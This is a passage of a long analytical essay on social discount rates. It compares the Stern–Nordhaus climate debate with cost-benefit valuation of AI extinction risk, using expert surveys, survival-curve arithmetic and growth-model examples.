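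Averaging ethical views also produces plans that people will later want to abandon. Using the mixture in the table, a committee today would discount 2136 relative to 2126 at about 1.4% a year. A committee in 2126 that started again with the same even odds would use 3.4%. If the odds concerned facts, a century of evidence should have changed them by then, but there may be no comparable evidence about what people owe to their descendants.

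### How the payoff moves with the economy

Weitzman calculated the 1.7% rate for climate projects with similar arithmetic. His β (beta) measures how closely a project's payoff follows the returns of the whole economy. He averaged two discount factors, giving a weight of β to the one at the 7% return on shares and the remaining weight to the one at the 1% return on Treasury bills. With β at 0.5, the average factor over a century is 0.184, which is equivalent to a rate of 1.7% a year. Even if β were 0.9, the rate would be only 3.3%. Over ten years, a β of 0.5 gives 3.6%, so the averaging lowers the rate much less for a project to prevent a catastrophe in the next decade.

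The low rate depends on using observed returns. The textbook formulas predict nearly equal returns, and with those β makes almost no difference. The right rate for climate policy therefore depends partly on the unsolved asset-return puzzles.

Gollier shows how rare disasters could solve them. With no change in ethical assumptions, a 1% chance each year of consumption falling by half lowers the rate for safe projects from 3.8% to 0.7%, and raises the extra return required on a project that moves in step with the economy from about 0.2 points to 2.5. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that the same practical and ethical reasons bear on the choice of a discount rate and on whether to include remote catastrophes in the model, so economists cannot settle one without considering the other.

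β can also be negative, if a project pays most when the economy does badly. In Gollier's example of growth and decline, a project that pays $5,500 if the economy shrinks and $500 if it grows has an expected payoff of $1,000. It is worth $4,068 today, because the money would arrive when people needed it most, and the equivalent discount rate is −1.4%. A project with the same expected payoff that pays $100 in the bad case and $1,100 in the good one is worth $83.

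Economists still disagree about whether β is positive or negative for climate policy. If the main uncertainty is about productivity, a richer world will emit more and have more to lose, so cutting emissions brings the largest benefits when people are richer, and β is positive. If the main uncertainty is about how harmful warming is, the benefits are largest when damage has already made people poorer, and β is negative. Gollier and two co-authors varied the assumptions in DICE and found a β close to 1, largely because the model makes damage proportional to output.

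The range for AI could be wider still. Suppose AI is equally likely to cause a boom, in which consumption grows by 10% a year for 20 years, or a slump, in which it shrinks by 1% a year. With δ at zero and η at 2, preventing a £200 loss that would occur only in the boom is worth £1.83 today, while preventing one that would occur only in the slump is worth £149. An analyst would have to know whether the danger lies in the boom or the slump before β could be of much use. The method also assumes survivors whose consumption can be high or low, so it suits a financial crash or a crippling cyberattack better than extinction.

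### What the experts recommended

Another approach was to measure how much economists disagreed. Weitzman had asked more than 2,000 of them for a discount rate in a survey published in 2001, and their answers ran from −3% to 27%, but he did not ask for their reasons. In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed a narrower group, people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. Of the 627 they identified, 197 took part in 2014, and 185 of those gave numbers.

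The survey asked respondents to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that would affect later generations. They gave long-term values for growth, δ, η and the risk-free interest rate, and then recommended an overall rate, which did not have to follow from the other answers. They also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
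|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| Elasticity, η | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth, g | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |

At the most extreme discount rates, £100 due in a century is worth either £100 or less than a penny today. But 77% of the experts found 2% acceptable, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. More found Stern's 1.4% acceptable (58%) than Nordhaus's rate (31%), which Drupp and colleagues put at 4.5%. Only 5% would have relied on market returns alone, and 14% on ethics alone.

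Most of the experts did not simply apply the Ramsey formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's δ, η and g into it, the average result was 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the average rate the experts recommended. The formula's result matched the recommended rate for only 36 experts. Some said they had chosen a lower rate because growth was uncertain, or because unspoiled nature would become scarcer and more valuable.

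In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written on discounting. Twenty-nine replied, but only 15 gave numbers, so their averages are less reliable than the economists'. Their median rate was 2.4%, and all but one of the acceptable ranges they gave included 2%. One philosopher wanted η to be zero for wrongful harm to future generations and 1.5 for everything else, which would make the discount rate depend on who had caused the loss.

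The agreement on 2% is useful for a project that will pay a known sum to people in the next century. It is much less useful for extinction, because economists and philosophers reached similar rates from different values of δ and η. To run a climate model, Nesje and colleagues took the median δ and η from people who had answered both questions. These were 0.5% and 1 for the economists, and 0.075% and 1.25 for the philosophers. With 2% growth, the Ramsey formula gives almost identical rates of 2.5% and 2.6%. If only δ applies, a permanent stream of welfare is worth 200 years of current welfare to the median economist and 1,333 years to the median philosopher.

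Even the reasons given for a positive δ are difficult to apply to AI catastrophe. In both groups, the most common reason was the risk that humanity might not survive. One economist suggested about 0.2% a year for catastrophic risk. An analyst using that figure would first have to subtract any part of it due to AI.

A survey of experts does not settle how a government should combine their answers. Drupp and colleagues noted that it matters whether the experts disagree about values or are making different forecasts. If a hundred economists are all trying to forecast the same interest rate, their average should be more reliable than a typical forecast, so the spread of answers exaggerates the uncertainty. But if they disagree because they hold different moral views, they are not all estimating the same quantity.

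Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, suggested treating moral disagreement as a problem of collective choice. They described research showing that repeated votes on δ, by people who anticipate later votes, would lead to the median view, which was 0.5% in the survey. Another rule, which accounts for all generations' preferences, leads to a δ lower than any of the views it combines. That is awkward when the experts' most common answer is already zero. Choosing a rule for combining ethical views is itself an ethical decision, though voting has the advantage that people use it to settle other disagreements.

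### How far the models moved

Nordhaus used a δ of 3% in the early versions of DICE but had reduced it to 1.5% by 2008. His overall discount rate changed less, because he continued to match it to market returns. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, his baseline rate was 5.5% in 2007 and his preferred rate in recent work was 4.5%.

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version of the model, which changed the treatment of risk, the discount rates, and the representation of the carbon cycle and the climate. It produced a much higher social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The optimal policy allowed considerably less warming than before, and keeping warming to 2°C had become cheaper. A summary with the same title by the investment firm Mirova puts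 warming under the optimal policy at 2.6°C by 2100, compared with an earlier figure of 3.6°C.

These results brought Nordhaus closer to Stern's policy but do not show that Stern was right about discounting. The 2024 paper changed many parts of the model at once, whereas in 2006 Nordhaus had changed δ alone and could measure its effect. Nesje and colleagues used a different update of DICE, published in 2020. In that version, the economists' median values and the philosophers' median values both led to warming of about 1.4°C by 2100 and a social cost of carbon slightly above $200 a ton in 2020.

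The discount rate still makes a large difference when everything else stays fixed. For an assessment of the debate in the winter of 2025–26, the Cato Institute ran GIVE, a newer climate model built by researchers at Resources for the Future and the University of California, Berkeley. Changing only δ and η within the range found in the literature moved the social cost of carbon from $39 to $279 a ton. When the damage was adjusted for people's rising incomes but not otherwise discounted, the social cost was $319 a ton.

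American policy has swung at least as widely. The official social cost of carbon for 2020 was $42 under Barack Obama, $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden, whose administration also cut the main discount rate for public projects from 7% to 2%. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon. The Cato Institute saw no consensus on discounting after decades of debate, but it went too far in arguing that any rate is as legitimate as any other from an economic perspective. Economics cannot choose between two consistent moral views, but it can show that someone has counted a risk twice, or has used values for the climate that they would refuse to apply to saving or foreign aid.

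The sensible lesson for AI is to publish results for a range of discount rates. Suppose that a safety programme breaks even at Stern's δ if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and that the value of the lost future is 1/δ years of present welfare. To break even at the experts' median δ of 0.5%, the programme would need to lower the probability by one in 20,000, and at 3% by one in 3,333. If it would plausibly lower the probability by one in 1,000, people who hold any of these views can support it. If it would lower the probability by only one in 10,000, whether it is worthwhile depends on the choice of δ, and analysts should tell readers so.

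### Setting a limit

Nordhaus advised limiting dangerous warming directly, and some of the experts Drupp and colleagues surveyed suggested something similar. They would first set the physical limits that justice between generations requires, then use discounting only to choose among policies that stay within those limits.

de Ávila Peres (2024), in *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon*, a working paper from Brazil's central bank, recommended this as a way past the Stern–Nordhaus dispute. Politicians agree on a target, such as the one in the Paris climate agreement, and economists calculate the carbon price that would meet it. This gives the price a basis in commitments that governments have already made, and nobody has to estimate what a flood in 2200 is worth today.

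Even if everyone accepts the same fixed limit on accumulated emissions, the discount rate still affects when people make the cuts. Weitzman explained that, on the cheapest path to that limit, the carbon price rises at roughly the rate of interest. Over 50 years, it would double at 1.4% and rise twelvefold at 5%. A planner with a high rate therefore starts with a lower price and leaves more of the cuts until later.

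For AI, the equivalent would be a maximum tolerable risk. Suppose a government will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the next decade, and its advisers estimate the chance at 0.5% if it does nothing. The government has three measures available. Their costs and effects are invented for this example and can be added together.

| Measure | Cost | Reduction in risk | Cost divided by reduction |
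|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $10 billion | 0.20 points | $5 trillion |
| Security | $20 billion | 0.15 points | $13 trillion |
| Emergency controls | $40 billion | 0.05 points | $80 trillion |

The government needs all three measures to meet its limit, at a cost of $70 billion. The last column shows how large the loss from a catastrophe would have to be for each measure to pass a cost-benefit test. If the government insists on the third measure, it implicitly values the loss at $80 trillion or more, even if it has never discussed a discount rate. Someone who valued the loss at $50 trillion would stop after the second measure and accept a risk of 0.15%. People therefore still have to value the future when they set a limit, but they can argue about a level of risk they understand before they argue about δ.

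A limit on AI risk would be much harder to enforce than a limit on warming, because nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way scientists measure temperatures and emissions. A developer could meet the target by hiring forecasters who give lower estimates. In practice a regulator would have to set rules for things it can observe, such as whether a system can help make a weapon or whether its operators can shut it down, and then judge how those rules affect the risk.

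The government would also have to say whose risk the limit covers and for how long. If ten developers each create a separate 0.1% risk, the total is about 1%. A limit of 0.1% a year would allow a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over a century, the same as the extinction risk implied by Stern's δ.

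## How much does the rate matter when the catastrophe is near and the loss permanent?

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade or two, much sooner than most of the damage in the climate dispute. Discounting therefore has less time to shrink the loss, which should make the choice of rate less important. But extinction is permanent, so the loss includes every later year, and the rate also affects how much those years count.

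### Losing every year after a given date

Assume that the population stays constant and that each year of human life is as good as the last. Call the welfare of everyone alive in one such year one unit. A catastrophe in T years that ends human life destroys every later year, and the year at date t has a weight of e^(−δt) today. Adding up those weights from T to infinity gives the present value of the loss, measured in years of present welfare:

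e^(−δT)/δ

This is 1/δ, the value of a permanent stream that starts today, discounted for the wait. Growth and η do not appear because the formula adds up welfare rather than money.

| Years until the loss begins | Loss at δ = 0.1% | Loss at δ = 1.5% | Loss at δ = 3% | Loss at 0.1% divided by loss at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 years | 67 years | 33 years | 30 |
| 10 | 990 | 57 | 25 | 40 |
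| 50 | 951 | 31 | 7.4 | 128 |
| 100 | 905 | 15 | 1.7 | 545 |
| 194 | 824 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 8,300 |

The last row describes a loss that starts in 2200, the year Nordhaus chose in 2006 for his wrinkle, with the delay counted from 2006. A planner with Stern's δ gives this loss about 8,300 times as much weight as a planner with a δ of 3%, or 4,700 times as much if they count from 2026. For a catastrophe in ten years, the ratio is only 40.

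The ratio in the last column equals 30 × e^(0.029T), where T is the wait in years. The 30 is 3% divided by 0.1%, and it arises because the loss never ends. The exponential factor reflects the wait, and is 278 for 194 years but only 1.34 for ten. Bringing the catastrophe closer therefore removes nearly all the disagreement caused by the wait, but the two planners would still differ by a factor of 30 even if the world ended tomorrow. If the same yearly loss began in ten years but stopped 40 years later, its present value would be 39 times the yearly loss at 0.1% and 17 times at 3%, a ratio of just over two.

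The two planners also care about different parts of the future. At 3%, 93% of the discounted loss from a catastrophe ten years from now falls within the next century, compared with 9% at a rate of 0.1%.

The date matters far more to the planner with the high rate. Moving the catastrophe from 194 years away to ten years away multiplies the present value of the loss by 250 at 3%, but by only 1.2 at 0.1%. Someone with a conventional δ can consistently ignore a speculative disaster in 2200 and take one in the 2030s very seriously. Nordhaus objects that a near-zero δ makes people pay almost as much to prevent a problem in 2400 as one in 2200, but this is no reason to dismiss a danger that may be ten years off.

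A factor of 40 is still large, but other disagreements about AI are of similar size. The researchers' median answers of 5% and 10% are 13 and 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, although the two groups answered somewhat different questions. Estimates of how much risk a programme would remove could easily vary as widely. The discount rate was by far the largest source of disagreement in the climate dispute, but it may not be for a near catastrophe.

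In some comparisons the rate makes no difference. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), noticed this in an earlier paper by Charles Jones and worked out how far it extends. Suppose that developing a technology leaves humanity with a probability s of surviving, and that survivors are k times as well off in every later year. If the future without the technology has a discounted value of V, developing it is worth s × k × V, which exceeds V whenever s is greater than 1/k. V cancels, so the result doesn't depend on δ. A technology that permanently doubled the quality of life would justify up to a 50% risk of extinction, and a tenfold improvement would justify up to 90%, which Ord found "a little disconcerting".

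The discount rate cancels out when the benefit and the loss both last forever and start at the same time. It does not cancel out if people can reach the same technology more safely by waiting, because they then have to weigh a temporary delay against a permanent loss. It also does not cancel out for money spent now. Most proposals for making AI safer involve delay or spending, so the rate still matters.

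### What a ten-year programme would have to achieve

Suppose a programme costs 1% of the world's consumption every year for ten years and reduces the probability of extinction at the end of that decade. To compare its cost with the loss, an analyst needs to know how much consumption a year of life is worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values the remaining life of an average American, about 40 years, at 180 times a year's consumption, or about 4.5 years' consumption for each year of life.

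1. The programme costs 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 of a year's consumption.
2. The catastrophe destroys 4.5 × e^(−10δ)/δ years' consumption. At δ = 3%, that is 4.5 × 24.7, or 111.
3. At 3%, the break-even risk reduction is therefore 0.1/111, or 0.09%.

| δ | Loss, in years' consumption | Break-even cut in risk | The same, with costs also discounted | Break-even cut if the loss begins in 194 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
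| 0.1% | 4,455 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.003% |
| 1.5% | 258 | 0.04% | 0.036% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 111 | 0.09% | 0.078% | 22% |

All the cuts in risk are in percentage points, so a cut of 0.09% lowers the risk from, say, 1% to 0.91%. The main column leaves the costs undiscounted, which slightly overstates them. Discounting them lowers the break-even cut by about a seventh at a 3% discount rate and barely changes it at 0.1%.

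The last column changes only the date of the catastrophe. A planner with a δ of 3% would pay for the programme only if it cut the risk of the distant catastrophe by at least 22 percentage points, which in practice means not paying. For the near catastrophe, the same planner would pay for a cut of about 0.09 percentage points.

Whether such a cut is realistic depends on the size of the risk. If the probability of extinction is the superforecasters' 0.38%, the programme has to remove about 25% of that risk at a δ of 3%, 10% at 1.5%, and 0.6% at Stern's rate. If the probability is 5%, removing 2% of the risk is enough even at a δ of 3%. A government that cannot settle the ethical argument could still make progress by finding out which probability is more accurate.

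The table is an illustration and is unsuitable for setting a budget. It assumes that everyone dies on a known date, that the programme has a known effect and causes no harm, that δ never changes, and that losing 1% of consumption is equally bad for everyone. Its value for a year of life comes from the risks that living Americans accept but is applied to the whole world and to people not yet born, which many economists and philosophers would dispute. If a year of life were worth half as much, every break-even cut would double.

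Changing the date of the catastrophe within the range that Jones considers, from five to 20 years, has a modest effect. At 3%, the break-even cut is 0.08% for a catastrophe in five years and 0.12% for one in 20, if the programme costs the same. The assumption of constant welfare matters much more, at least when δ is low. If total welfare grew by 0.1% a year for ever, either because people lived better or because there were more of them, the growth would exactly offset Stern's discounting and the loss would be infinite. At 3%, the same growth would raise the loss by about 4%.

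### What Stern's 0.1% assumes about survival

Stern's team gave δ a value above zero only because humanity might not survive. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why a planner should treat extinction differently from ordinary death. Someone who cares only about herself discounts for both, since either would stop her from enjoying her savings. If her yearly risk of dying is 1.25% and the risk of extinction is 0.1%, she discounts at about 1.35%. A planner who cares about a whole population of constant size discounts at only 0.1%, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

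On this reading, 1/δ is the average number of years humanity has left. The 990 years in the earlier table are a forecast of how many years of human life will follow the next decade, and the planner doesn't give people less weight for being born later. So if people who reject pure time preference disagree about whether δ is 0.1% or 0.01%, their disagreement is a factual one about how long humanity will last, although Stern and Nordhaus's dispute over δ is ethical.

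As a forecast of extinction risk, 0.1% a year looks reasonable for a century and odd for much longer periods. It implies a 90.5% chance of surviving a century, but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is about how long people have already been farming. The online essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes the figure for a century as depressingly plausible and the longer ones as far too pessimistic.

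The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) and again in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018) that the rate should be below 0.01% a year. At 0.01%, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the century and a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years, and the average future lasts 10,000 years instead of 1,000. The ten-year programme would then break even with a cut of about one in 450,000.

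Ng had reason to think that natural dangers are rare. Asteroid strikes that do worldwide damage but don't threaten human survival happen about once in 120,000 years. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at one in 10,000 per century, or roughly 0.0001% a year. Stern's figure is about a thousand times higher, so if it is even roughly right, almost all of the risk must come from human activity.

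One argument for a much higher rate starts from the fact that we have found no sign of other civilisations. Our galaxy has billions of planets, so if civilisations often lasted a long time, some should have reached us by now. Perhaps most destroy themselves soon after they reach our stage of technology. Ng replied that the galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so visitors travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light could still take tens of thousands or millions of years to arrive. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, because the galaxy is billions of years old, which leaves ample time for such journeys.

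Someone who finds Stern's and Ng's figures equally credible should average the survival probabilities they imply, not the annual risks themselves. Over 10,000 years, the average survival probability is 18%, equivalent to a constant risk of 0.017% a year, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The average length of the future is 5,500 years. This applies Weitzman's averaging method to a disagreement about facts.

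### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argued that a high extinction risk can make prevention less urgent, although it seems to make it more so. He was challenging the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. That claim is a main support for longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing people can do today is usually whatever does most for the far future.

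Thorstad began with a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Suppose people can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries.

1. Their action raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
2. If humanity survives, this century and the expected centuries after it are together worth v/r.
3. Multiplying the two gives f × v, and r cancels.

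Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving the larger risk lowers it by more percentage points, but the future it protects is expected to be shorter. Eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century. A reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when risk is high. Lowering the risk by one point is worth five years if the risk is 20% in every century, and 50 years if it is 2%.

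The claim still fails for someone who expects high risk, even if they are optimistic about how good the future could be. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 present centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the values are 4.5 and almost 50,000. Even a programme that removed a tenth of a 20% risk in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

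Thorstad thought the best solution was to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive it. The table uses his formula to give the value, in centuries of present welfare, of an action that reduces this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The column for one century extends his results.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
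|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |
| It never passes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The same action can be worth ten years or 20,000 years, depending entirely on what happens after the present danger. A long dangerous period is nearly as bad as an endless one, because humanity would probably not survive to the end of it.

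Thorstad doubted that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Some hope that humanity will become wiser, but they have not explained how this would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered virus that could travel on the settlers' ships.

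Thorstad took an economic argument more seriously. As societies grow richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner had shown in a growth model that this spending could drive risk towards zero. Thorstad objected that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the worst risks come from technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, and people who think risk is high generally complain that they don't.

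*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questioned the assumption that the risk is constant. Nuclear war can happen in any year that the weapons exist, so the danger accumulates. The arrival of superintelligent AI may instead be dangerous only once. It may also be impossible to build such a system, in which case there is no yearly risk from it. And a benign superintelligence might permanently suppress the other dangers. The reply put the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement.

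Thorstad mentioned the idea that AI could end the dangerous period but set it aside as too complicated for one paper. Whether AI could do so is the central question for AI risk, and neither answer is certain. Controlling one generation of AI systems does not guarantee control of the next, and someone might still use AI to make a virus after the systems become reliable. A superintelligence powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe could also permanently ruin humanity's prospects if its aims were bad.

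Even a small chance of lasting safety raises the average a lot. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, and if it never changes, the future is worth about 450 years on average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to Ng's 0.01% a year after advanced AI arrives. The average rises to about 1,400 years, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely case. With a 5% chance of a million safe years, the average would exceed 50,000 years. Thorstad's assumption of constant risk is overconfident because it gives no weight to lasting safety. But an average that includes that possibility depends mainly on the most hopeful forecast one is willing to consider.

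This argument matters less for the ten-year programme than it seems to. With a permanent risk of 20% a century, the programme breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by 0.005%, or one in 20,000. That is a larger cut than the one required at Stern's δ, but much smaller than the one required at 3%. Persistent risk undermines the claim that prevention is astronomically more important than fighting poverty or disease, which weakens the case for extreme sacrifices such as very long pauses. But it gives little reason to reject a fairly cheap measure that clearly works, and Thorstad allowed that such measures might be worthwhile.

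Persistent risk has a different effect on the decision to build AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner considered a planner with a 3% discount rate who expects advanced AI to raise economic growth to 30% a year. The planner would accept a one-time, immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%, but would never build AI if it brought a continuing risk that rose with consumption. In Thorstad's model, later dangers come whatever people do and so make surviving this century less valuable, whereas this planner can avoid the continuing risk by not building AI.

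### Counting AI risk twice

Ng used a house in a bushfire-prone area to illustrate the difference between dangers that a policy can change and those it cannot. A greater danger of fire makes redecorating less worthwhile, because the new decoration may burn, but it may give the owner more reason to clear the brush around the house. Ng complained that most economic analyses took δ as given even for policies meant to reduce the danger, which is like assuming that clearing the brush would not protect the house.

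In the analogy, more danger can also make prevention less worthwhile. If fires will keep coming after the owner has cleared the brush, the house is worth less and so is protecting it, which is Thorstad's point. Ng accepted that the two effects work in opposite directions and that either could be stronger. Of the total risk, only the part that remains after the policy should reduce the value of what the policy saves.

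The way to keep them apart is to draw two survival curves, one with the policy and one without. Each gives the probability that humanity is still alive in every future year. If S₁(t) is the curve with the policy and S₀(t) the curve without it, the benefit in years of present welfare is the sum over all future years of

[S₁(t) − S₀(t)] × e^(−δt)

Here δ contains only pure time preference and may be zero. Ord's paper separates survival from time preference in the same way. A constant hazard from other causes can stay in the discount rate as a shortcut because it lowers both curves in the same proportion. AI risk can't be included this way because it doesn't affect the two curves proportionally.

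Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity in ten years' time, that a programme would reduce this to 5%, and that all other causes together carry a risk of 0.1% a year. Suppose also that there is no pure time preference. If humanity survives AI, the years after the first decade are worth e^(−0.01)/0.001, or 990 years, so the programme is worth 5% of that, or 49.5 years.

If the analyst also includes AI risk in the discount rate, a 10% risk over ten years adds a yearly hazard of 1.05%, bringing the total to 1.15%.

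| Where the analyst puts the AI risk | Value of the years after the first decade | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| In the outcomes only | 990 years | 49.5 years |
| In the outcomes, and in the rate for ten years | 891 | 44.6 |
| In the outcomes, and in the rate for ever | 77 | 3.9 |
| In a fixed rate only | 77 | 0 |

The second row shows simple double counting, which here reduces the programme's value by only a tenth. The third row adds another mistake by treating a one-time danger as permanent, and the value falls by a factor of 13. That mistake is easy to make because most economic models use a single constant rate. In the last row the programme appears worthless because, by assumption, it cannot change the risk.

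The error can also reverse a decision. The earlier programme cost a tenth of a year's consumption, equivalent to about 0.022 years of life. If it reduced the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 0.099 years, well above its cost. Counting AI risk both in the outcomes and permanently in the discount rate would make the saving appear to be only 0.008 years, and the programme would be rejected.

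As with market rates, the error grows with the danger. If the risk were 50% and the programme reduced it to 45%, the correct value would still be 49.5 years, but the calculation in the third row would give about four months. This resembles Growiec and Prettner's "paradox of doom", in which people who fear extinction become more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They argue that this could help to explain why governments spend so little on such risks. They make an exception for cases where people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk, and that exception covers all appraisals of AI safety spending. The paradox therefore gives a government no reason to value prevention less, though it may describe how frightened people behave.

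Climate modellers have also had to choose between taking catastrophe risk as given and making it depend on what happens within the model. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, by Méjean and colleagues, distinguishes the two approaches and reports that models with random tipping points justify deeper emissions cuts than models without them. Jones's model of AI spending rightly treats AI as bringing a single risk of extinction that spending can reduce. Jones would include asteroids and other separate dangers through the discount factor.

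Separating the risks is harder when someone starts from a ready-made figure such as Stern's 0.1%, which his team did not divide by cause. If natural dangers account for only a thousandth of it, the rest must come from war, pandemics, technology and other human causes, which may include AI. Suppose AI accounts for half of the 0.1%, and the danger from it will be over within a decade. Taking that half out of the discount rate and counting it among the outcomes instead would roughly double the future at stake, from 1,000 years to 2,000, and halve the risk reduction a safety programme needs to break even.

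## Can a formula built for richer future people price human extinction?

The survival-curve calculation counts years of human life rather than money. Most economic appraisals start from money and use the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, to convert future sums into present ones. Advanced AI could make the ηg term very large. If consumption per person grew by 10% a year and η were 2, that term would add 20 percentage points to r. With Stern's δ of 0.1%, £100 due in 20 years would then be worth £1.80 today.

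An analyst who applied a high consumption discount rate to lives would conclude that people alive in 20 years hardly matter, although a pure time preference rate (δ) of 0.1% gives their welfare 98% of the weight of ours. The high rate is correct for discounting future consumption, but not for discounting lives.

### An extra pound and a whole life

The Ramsey rate measures the value of one more unit of consumption to someone who will be alive anyway. After 20 years of 10% growth, that person consumes 7.4 times as much as people do now. With η at 2, an extra pound does her about 1/55 as much good, because she already has so much. That is a sensible reason not to save money for her, but it doesn't justify letting her die, since extinction would take away everything she has.

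When η is 2, a person's yearly welfare can be written as ū − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level and ū is a constant. If ū is 7, a value explained below, a year of life has a welfare of 6 today and 6.86 after the boom. The boom therefore raises welfare per year by 14% but reduces the value of an extra unit of consumption by 98%.

The same comparison works in money, provided that the analyst lets the money value of a life rise with income.

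1. Today a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.
2. In 20 years, an extra unit of consumption adds only 1/55 as much welfare as it does now. It would therefore take about 375 times today's yearly consumption to match the welfare of one year of life.
3. Discounting that sum at 20.1% a year for 20 years multiplies it by 0.018, which gives 6.7.

The ηg term raises the money value of life in the second step and cancels that increase in the third. This leaves a small discount for δ and a small gain from higher living standards. An analyst who kept the value of a year of life at six times today's consumption and still discounted at 20.1% would get 0.11, which is too low by a factor of about 60. An agency with one fixed value of life and one market-based discount rate could easily make this mistake.

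### Has growth started to accelerate?

Growth of 10% a year is still hypothetical. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of a singularity, which he defined as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. He proposed six tests, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and concluded that the singularity was "not near".

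AI has advanced a great deal since then. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, including interest rates and electricity generation. It drops his expectation that capital would grow faster than output, because machines that can run an economy by themselves might keep raising output per unit of capital.

On 1 July 2026, two of the lab's 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which had been rising for years. Growth in output and productivity showed no break from the past.

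More recent figures are similar. American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Labour productivity rose 2.1% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*.

These numbers are poor evidence about what AI can do. Charles Jones pointed out in a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. But the numbers do mean that an analyst who puts 10% growth into the Ramsey formula is describing a scenario and should not use the resulting rate for ordinary projects.

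### How good is it to be alive?

Stern and Nordhaus never had to answer this question. If the same number of people live under both policies, adding a constant to everyone's welfare doesn't change the difference in total welfare between the policies. Economists could therefore choose any convenient constant or leave it out.

The constant in the welfare function matters when comparing survival with extinction, because one of the two futures has nobody in it. Suppose η is 2 and an economist leaves out the constant, so that welfare is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. If death counts as zero, the model implies that extinction would be an improvement. The economist has to decide how far above zero an ordinary life is, and that choice strongly affects the result.

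Jones sets the constant ū using the value of a statistical life. If the life of an American with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. (His later figure of 4.5 comes from a higher estimate of consumption.) This makes ū equal to 6 when η is 1, 7 when η is 2 and 6.5 when η is 3.

The formula works reasonably well for the average American but badly for the world. With η at 2, it implies that life is no better than death at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With η at 3, that threshold is about $11,000. A large part of humanity lives on less than that, and these people plainly value their lives. With η at 1, the threshold falls to about $100, which is easier to believe, but that value of η has other strange consequences.

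### Jones's gamble

Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The final version, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, contains two models.

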